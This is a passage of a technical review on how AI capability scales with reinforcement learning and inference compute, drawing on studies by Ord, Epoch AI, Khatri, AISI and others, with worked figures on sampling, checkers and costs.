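The estimate uses 18 months of releases, with release date as a proxy for everything that improved apart from loss. It therefore can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of better fine-tuning data or longer reasoning during the test. Because every model in the sample is a reasoning model, the estimate also leaves out the first big step, from GPT-4o to o1. Limiting the sample to one developer's models changed the result more than Ivanov's other checks did, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

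Training aimed at benchmarks could make the share too high. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular tests, and sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. Such optimisation would raise scores without lowering loss. If it accounted for two points a year of each trend, removing it would leave 4.9 and 11.3, and the share would fall to 43%.

At the leading companies, the gains at a fixed loss have sometimes been faster. The Sonnet models gained 10.5 AECI points in eight months, or about 16 a year, and OpenAI's models gained 6.5 points in the four months from o1 to o3 with almost no change in loss. Both cases are from the early days of reasoning models, when large gains were still easy to get, so they don't show that the leading companies could keep up such a rate for years.

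Ivanov is least sure what would happen if companies agreed to cap loss and put all their effort into post-training and inference compute. They might improve faster at a fixed loss than they do now, or they might exhaust the gains that their existing base models can support. Larsen and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but say it is unclear how much future progress in post-training depends on better base models. Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that the answer varies by task, since small models caught up in mathematics but not in knowledge, and AI research needs both.

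## How reinforcement learning scales

The gains that loss doesn't explain come largely from reinforcement learning (RL) and the longer reasoning it makes possible. Public curves for RL on reasoning tasks go back only to 2024, cover much smaller ranges of compute than the pre-training curves, and are harder to extend.

### One training step

RL is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass tests. At each step, the model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, and the program scores each attempt 1 or 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the average for their task more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The adjusted model attempts the next batch.

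In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

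RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, and at 0.1% the chance is under 2%. Developers also need enough tasks of the right difficulty. Khatri's team permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

### How little one score teaches

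In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token. In RL, an attempt of 10,000 tokens may receive only a single right-or-wrong score, which carries one bit of information if success and failure were equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the score carries 0.08 bits on average. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's code is 1.10 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens of that code contain about 11,000 bits that the model couldn't predict.

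RL also takes more compute per token than pre-training, about eight operations per parameter instead of six, because the model has to write each token before learning from it. Chips also run less efficiently while a model is writing. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5% to 20% of peak speed in RL and 15% to 35% in pre-training. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that RL offers 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

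Fewer bits don't mean proportionally less progress, because much of the information in ordinary text concerns names and phrasing, whereas the single bit in RL indicates whether the answer was right. If RL's disadvantage is a constant factor, it shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic compute axis without changing its slope. The slope gets worse if the disadvantage grows during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. If their length rises in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

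Developers can get more training signal from an attempt by scoring its intermediate steps. But *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a learned verifier for those steps needs inference compute of its own, while a simple check of the final answer needs little.

### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two curves of accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from them.

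In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord judged that each panel covered roughly a hundredfold range of compute. Across that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. Because the RL slope is half as steep, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. OpenAI's later curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, as accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute.

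Ord also divides the gain from RL into two parts. A reasoning model does somewhat better than its base model when both write answers of the same length, and it can also make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one early comparison. Ord finds that the longer reasoning contributed most of the improvement. The developer pays for training once, but the customer pays for the longer reasoning with every answer.

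The o1 chart may even overstate the gains from RL. A model's attempts tend to get longer during training, and Khatri's team had to cut them off to keep their length from growing out of control. If OpenAI let o1's reasoning grow, some of the rise in the training panel came from longer reasoning, and RL at a fixed length would have achieved less than the slope suggests.

Ord's most striking number, a millionfold increase in RL compute, needs more caution because a small change in the slope has a large effect on it. He takes a hundredfold increase in pre-training, about the difference between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, to be worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Matching that through RL takes a millionfold increase if ten times the RL compute is worth about three times the inference compute, but a 100,000-fold increase if it is worth four times.

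### What the replies change

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument. When a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, more inference compute is often a cheaper way to improve its results than more RL. But RL also enables models to do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, and for those tasks, inference compute can't be traded for RL.

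Even if this objection is right, longer outputs still cost more to generate. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL's gains come mostly with longer reasoning, since harder tasks often require more steps and RL makes them possible largely by making longer outputs productive. However, only Ord treats RL training and longer reasoning as competing ways to spend compute.

RL can shorten a model's reasoning for part of a training run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a run that rewarded correct answers but penalised long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

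Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it depends on a few points read from a chart without numbers. Better tasks and training methods have probably made RL more efficient since o3. In Khatri's experiments, which were far smaller than OpenAI's runs, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL method.

### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula that could predict the result of a long RL run from its early part. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

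R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts the model gets right on problems kept out of training, and C is the RL compute used so far. R₀ is the value of R before RL, and A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the available gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000. These are good predictions, but they extend the compute two- or threefold, whereas Marin's pre-training forecast extended it 300-fold. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve doesn't show how well the skill transfers.

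The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the error of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, which fits Ord's emphasis on longer reasoning. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast the model reached the ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling itself.

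A flattening RL curve may therefore mean only that one recipe, model or set of tasks has reached its limit. Small experiments can also make a method look too promising, because some methods that did better early in training levelled off at lower performance.

The slopes in this study are much steeper than those Ord read off OpenAI's charts. Khatri's best recipe had a B of about 2, so going from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes four times the compute (16^(1/B)). Ord's 10,000-fold increase corresponds to a B of about 0.3, if accuracy can range from 0 to 100%. One possible reason is that Khatri's team trained repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so problems, while OpenAI could keep adding new ones. OpenAI's long, shallow line may consist of several short, steep curves, each with better tasks or methods than the last. If so, the line reflects how quickly the company found improvements as well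 as how well RL scales.

### What the 2026 studies add

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, which has no ceiling, on a logarithmic compute axis. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost identical, each with an average R² above 0.99.

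Scores from the run trained on both mathematics and coding problems then flattened, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line. A forecaster looking at the first 200 steps couldn't have told which run was approaching a ceiling. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

Meta has published a rare RL curve for a large commercial model, Muse Spark. The model's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and its scores on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. That is encouraging, but Cheng's runs show that a straight stretch can't rule out a ceiling. Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because each step uses more compute when attempts get longer.

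Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much longer extrapolations in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), using small networks in two computer games instead of language models. The average game score didn't follow a predictable curve. Elo ratings, which depend on how often one player beats another, rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute, so a player with ten times the compute would win about four times out of five. The trend held for up to 100 times the compute. But in one game the best network size didn't grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws won't exist for every RL environment.

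None of these experiments varied pre-training and RL together. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did so with chess, which is cheap enough for many complete runs. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles. The model earned a point only if it found every move of the solution. They ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and pre-training length, and fitted this formula:

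R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate after RL, L is the pre-training loss, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the success rate at C_ref for a given loss, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pre-training tokens, T.

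Models with lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of RL, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by success more closely as RL increased. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, each pre-trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

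If this holds for large models, a company that stopped improving its base models would also get less from RL. This is relevant to Ivanov's uncertainty about a cap on loss, because his rate of progress at a fixed loss came from a period when developers were improving both base models and RL. However, the models studied are tiny, and chess is less varied than the tasks companies train on.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities or makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. In Cheng's experiments, RL often reduced that number at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics, even though the success rate per attempt rose. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024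 attempts from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the average number of different methods across 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but about 13% of answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 answers. Sixteen is a small sample, so the base model might have used some of those methods occasionally. Shen and colleagues found that RL on hard chess puzzles sometimes made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. RL can apparently do more than strengthen what the base model already does often, but its results still depend heavily on that model.

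### When RL catches up with pre-training

RL compute could grow extremely fast at first because it was so small compared with pre-training compute. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes total training compute if pre-training stays the same.

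| RL compute (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first two tenfold increases multiply RL compute by 100 but only double total training compute. Ord estimates that they improve the model as much as using ten times the inference compute on every answer would, so they were worthwhile even if RL scales poorly. The next tenfold increase improves the model about as much as the previous one did, but multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

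Vladimir Nesov, like Epoch AI, has argued that such rapid growth had to be temporary. Once RL takes up about half of a company's training budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget itself. If that budget grows fivefold a year, the next tenfold increase in RL takes about 17 months, compared with the four months Epoch AI cited for the early growth. Nesov suggests that RL's catch-up gave capability trends a one-off boost.

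The slowdown in compute does not necessarily mean a slowdown in capability. Ord wrote in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase would probably end cheap RL scaling. But Ivanov's open-weight models kept improving at a fixed loss until July 2026, although RL may account for only part of that improvement.

### The ratio in 2026

Companies have disclosed little about how much compute they now use for RL relative to pre-training. Ord points to a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that the two amounts were already about equal for that model. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that more RL compute was producing major gains and was the companies' main focus, although pre-training was still improving.

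Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. The blog says no other AI lab has made such a statement. The report is weak evidence about the largest models, because RL compute can exceed the compute of a small pre-training run far more easily than that of a large one.

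Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models covers pre-training and RL combined, so it doesn't show how the compute was split between them. If those models used equal amounts for each, each stage took less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or FLOP. Under Epoch AI's mid-range assumptions, chips do about half as many operations per hour in RL as in pre-training. A company that split chip time equally between the two stages would therefore use only about a third of its training FLOP on RL.

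Equal shares may not be the best use of compute. In Shen's fitted chess results, the best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Commercial developers might want a larger share, because RL can teach skills that are hard to learn from existing text, such as operating software over many steps. Regulation could also increase RL's share. oaoage reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pre-training loss would shift development towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

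## How performance grows with inference compute

Reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, but developers and users still have to decide how much computing to pay for each time a model runs. They can use it for longer reasoning, repeated attempts, search, long sessions with tools, or teams of agents. These methods improve results in different ways and stop helping at different points.

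### Five ways to spend more on a task

Longer reasoning lets a model break a problem into steps, check a calculation or abandon a bad approach. The model itself selects the answer. Longer reasoning stops helping when the model can't evaluate whether its latest idea is better than the previous one, or when it starts repeating itself. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, also limits how long the reasoning can be.

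Developers can instead run the same model on the same task many times in parallel. A program then picks one answer, either by testing each one or by finding the most common one. Extra attempts don't help if the model never gets the task right or if there is no way to tell which attempt succeeded.

Search guided by a scorer combines these two methods. The model writes several possible next steps, and a second model, trained to judge partial solutions, scores them. The program then continues from the best ones. This saves compute by dropping bad attempts early. But the more steps the program tries, the more likely it is to find one that is wrong but gets a high score.

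An agent with tools repeatedly runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hours. The results expose mistakes that the model might not notice by reasoning alone. Long sessions overflow the context window, so the software around the model periodically shortens the record, which is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The software either keeps selected parts of the record or has a model summarise it. Both lose information, which eventually limits what longer sessions can achieve.

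A team of agents divides the task among several copies of a model, each with its own context window. One agent usually hands out the parts and combines the results. This suits work with many independent parts, such as searching a large program for bugs. But if a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, the team can't finish more than five times as fast as one agent, however many agents it has.

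### The mathematics of repeated sampling

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 51% with 35 attempts and 87% with 100. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, reaching a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.7/p attempts, so a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about 700,000.

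*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

The share of problems solved rises much more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every problem were equally difficult. A few attempts are enough for the easy ones, and after that only the hard ones are left. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 would have solved practically all.

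Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once often rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Differences in difficulty between problems can explain this pattern. On a single problem, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 90% over a roughly 22-fold increase in attempts. If success rates per attempt are spread fairly evenly across several powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, the average gain was about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase.

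For tasks with graded scores, such as how fast a program runs, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, an essay on tests of AI agents, predicts that keeping the best of k attempts will raise scores at most logarithmically with k. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2.

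### Why repeated sampling needs a checker

A correct attempt is useful only if someone can find it among the wrong ones. Software can check code and formal proofs, so Brown and colleagues could count every additional problem solved as a real improvement.

Even small flaws in the checker matter when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model is right in 2% of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 200 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 67% chance of being right. More attempts don't improve that figure. If the model is right in only 0.1% of attempts, the chance drops to 9%, so harder tasks need stricter checkers.

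Majority voting needs no checker, because it picks the most common answer. It works even if only 30% of attempts are right, provided the wrong answers are scattered. But if 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, more attempts make that answer more certain to win. In both cases, further attempts rarely change the winner once there are enough to show which answer the model gives most often. Brown and colleagues found that, without automatic checkers, the performance of both majority voting and learned scorers levelled off after several hundred attempts.

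### When inference can replace a larger model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared extra inference with a larger model. Adapting the inference method to each question's difficulty was more than four times as compute-efficient as choosing the best of N attempts. With equal total compute, a small model with extra inference could beat a model 14 times larger.

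That result held only on problems where the small model already had some success. The sampling formula shows why. If the model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, 100 attempts give it an 87% chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds on one attempt in a million, it needs about two million attempts to reach the same chance. A larger model may solve such a problem in a few attempts.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with scorer-guided inference, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The best method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. The comparisons cover only mathematics, where small models have also gained most from post-training, so the results may not hold in other fields. The parameter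 counts also leave out the scorer, which is itself a trained model.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used the published scores of many models to estimate how much extra inference makes up for less training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by only 14-fold. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10 to 100 times as much inference.

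The exchange rate is lower in compute than in tokens, because a smaller model does fewer operations per token. Under the Chinchilla split, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times the parameters, so the smaller model could use 14 times as many tokens with only four to five times as much inference compute. The models also come from different companies and years, so better post-training may explain part of the stronger group's advantage.

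The models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a fairer comparison, since OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents using tools, the smaller model gained more. The amount of extra inference needed to match a larger model therefore depends on the task, and extra inference is least able to replace a larger model on the hardest tasks. Scores also levelled off at some token budget in every release period, although on most tests newer models could use more tokens before this happened.

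### Equal gains need equal multiples

Inference compute drew attention because of a pattern in o1's results. The LessWrong post *Scaling inference* describes o1's accuracy on AIME as rising at a constant rate with the logarithm of inference compute. Ord reads that rate as about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, if reaching 20% took one unit of compute, reaching 50% would take 10 and reaching 80% would take 100. The second 30-point gain would therefore need 90 extra units, compared with 9 for the first. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that much of the excitement about o1 and o3 came from misreading charts with a logarithmic compute axis, on which an exponential rise in compute looks like a straight line.

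Pre-training also requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor for each further step of improvement. But the pre-training law predicts loss, and its formula has held over many orders of magnitude. The inference trend is in test scores, which can't exceed 100%, so the straight line must eventually flatten. Its slope also varies between models, tasks and methods. Pre-training improves a model's answers to many kinds of question, while inference compute improves only its performance on the task at hand.

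In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the slopes vary. They work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, giving them far larger token budgets than usual, context compaction and the chance to submit many answers. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

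| Test | Usual maximum budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
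| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained more per tenfold increase in token budget than Humanity's Last Exam did, though its total gain looks small because its budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. Its rate of gain is uncertain because it was measured over such a narrow range, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. HealthBench scores stayed flat over a 625-fold increase.

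Part of the difference comes from how well a model can detect its own errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25 points when the model received software feedback on whether each one was correct, but only 9 without it. Even the 9 points depend on a checker, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the last answer, success rates fell on most tests, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

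Tests also differ in whether one long attempt is better than several short ones. Splitting the same total budget over ten attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. These figures assume someone can identify the successful attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts overtook one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, apparently because they make better use of a single long attempt, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

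### Compute extrapolation

How long a model can usefully reason may depend on how long it reasoned during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) considers a model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task during reinforcement learning. It may improve with longer reasoning only up to 100,000 tokens, or it may keep improving at a million or even a billion. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

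A single unusually long training task shouldn't determine the limit, since a model learns little from one task. Tillman therefore sets the limit, N, at the amount of compute per task for which all the tasks that used more than N together took only 1% of training compute. Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the improvement beyond N divided by the improvement expected from the earlier curve. If a model gained 10 points per tenfold increase in compute up to N, and then 5 points between N and 10N, its slope is 0.5.

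Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate beyond their training budgets. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in several open-weight models. They let the models use up to 32,000 tokens on AIME 2025, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, and accuracy hardly rose between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Setlur and colleagues attribute a model's ability to keep improving beyond its training token budget to how well it can check its own work. In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. Models trained on Countdown with 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those budgets. The same base model was poor at checking long multiplication, and 16 times the compute raised accuracy on that task by at most 2%. After the researchers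 fine-tuned it on multiplication examples that included checks, it also kept improving beyond its training budget on multiplication.

The paper explains this by applying the repeated-sampling formula within a single answer. A model that recognises a correct result can keep trying until it finds one, so its chance of failure after k tries falls as (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. If it can't recognise a correct result, extra tries help little. The paper's 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with up to 16,000 tokens per answer, kept improving up to 32,000.

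Commercial models now appear to keep improving with much more inference compute. Tillman believes companies have begun to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite could be solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

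Outsiders can't confirm that this is extrapolation, because companies don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training. But a billion tokens per attempt would be hard to match in training. With the 768 attempts per step that Khatri's team typically used, one step would take 768 billion tokens, more than half of the text Chinchilla was trained on. The evidence for extrapolation is weaker at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model rereads towards its budget, so 100 calls with 100,000 tokens of context use 10 million tokens, however little the model writes. Some companies may well train on sessions of that size.

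Context compaction, which shortens the record of a session as it grows, helps explain how such long sessions are possible. The model never has to handle more text at once than its context window holds, so each part of a long session can resemble the shorter sessions it was trained on. But compaction also loses information. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how systems drop side constraints during compaction, such as an early instruction to leave a certain file alone.

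Tirmazi shows that some of this loss is unavoidable. Writing a summary is mathematically equivalent to sending a message of limited length to someone who must answer questions about the original. Suppose an agent must recognise every file it has already inspected, while mistaking at most 1% of new files for inspected ones. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for this purpose, needs about 10 bits per file, and no method can use far fewer. A summary of fixed length therefore can't meet this accuracy target once the agent has inspected enough files.

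Models can also stop making progress before they use up their tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer. Tillman expects better context management and teams of agents to raise both the performance ceiling and the rate at which performance grows with compute. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward.

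### Why modest budgets understate capability

If performance is still rising when a test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do with more compute. A fixed token budget limits performance most on long tasks. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required rose roughly in proportion to human time. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

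The relationship between how long a task takes a human and how many tokens a model needs for it is too loose to predict token use on much longer tasks. AISI says that an hour of human work takes millions of tokens and a week takes billions, which is roughly a thousandfold increase. But its fitted exponent is at most about 1, so a 40-hour task would need at most about 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

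AISI uses a stricter version of the time horizon, the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at that budget.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens because it is doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or because it is using more compute for the same amount of human work. Both seem to be true in AISI's figures, where the token budget rose 20-fold and the time horizon sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work roughly tripled.

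In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposed replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute. OpenAI has drawn such a curve for Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. After verifying the proof, the company measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute.

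Such measurements matter most for dangerous abilities, which a short test can easily miss. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, all five attempts in a five-attempt test will fail 90% of the time. An attacker who can make 100 attempts and check the results would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

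## What inference scaling costs and when it becomes affordable

A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over everyone who uses the model, but it pays for inference on every task. If a company spends an extra $1 billion on training a model that goes on to do 10 billion tasks, the training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task. If it instead gets the same improvement from longer reasoning at $5 a task, it pays $50 billion, and each further task adds another $5. An attacker may be willing to pay for 100 attempts to get one success, but few users could afford that on every task.

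A forecast therefore needs one date for when someone first demonstrates a capability at high cost and another for when it is cheap enough for wide use. As an example of the high initial cost, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The first date matters more for results that someone has to produce only once, such as a mathematical proof, which everyone can then use.

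### Ord's case that costs are rising

METR's headline time horizons leave out what the models cost to run. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) proposes measuring an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. If the time horizon and the cost per task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the time horizon, agents become less competitive with people even as they manage longer tasks.

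Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different budgets per task. He couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR runs each model until its results stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. On the chart, he marked each model's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. He put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour at best.

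| Model | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full time horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs 24 times as much. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that unsustainable spending on inference explains part of METR's trend, and that practical use will fall further and further behind the trend.

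The chart covers only a few models, and METR apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1. Ord warns that their true costs could be several times lower, so he puts little weight on the comparison with human wages.

### Redwood Research's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in February 2026 that a growing bill is not a problem if paying a person to do the work would also cost more. In his account, a model's cost stays at a roughly constant fraction of human cost until tasks approach the limit of its ability, and then the fraction rises steeply. A better model mainly raises that limit, so it can do longer tasks at the same fraction. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. He made an exception for some of the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending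 much more relative to human cost. His charts used invented data, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

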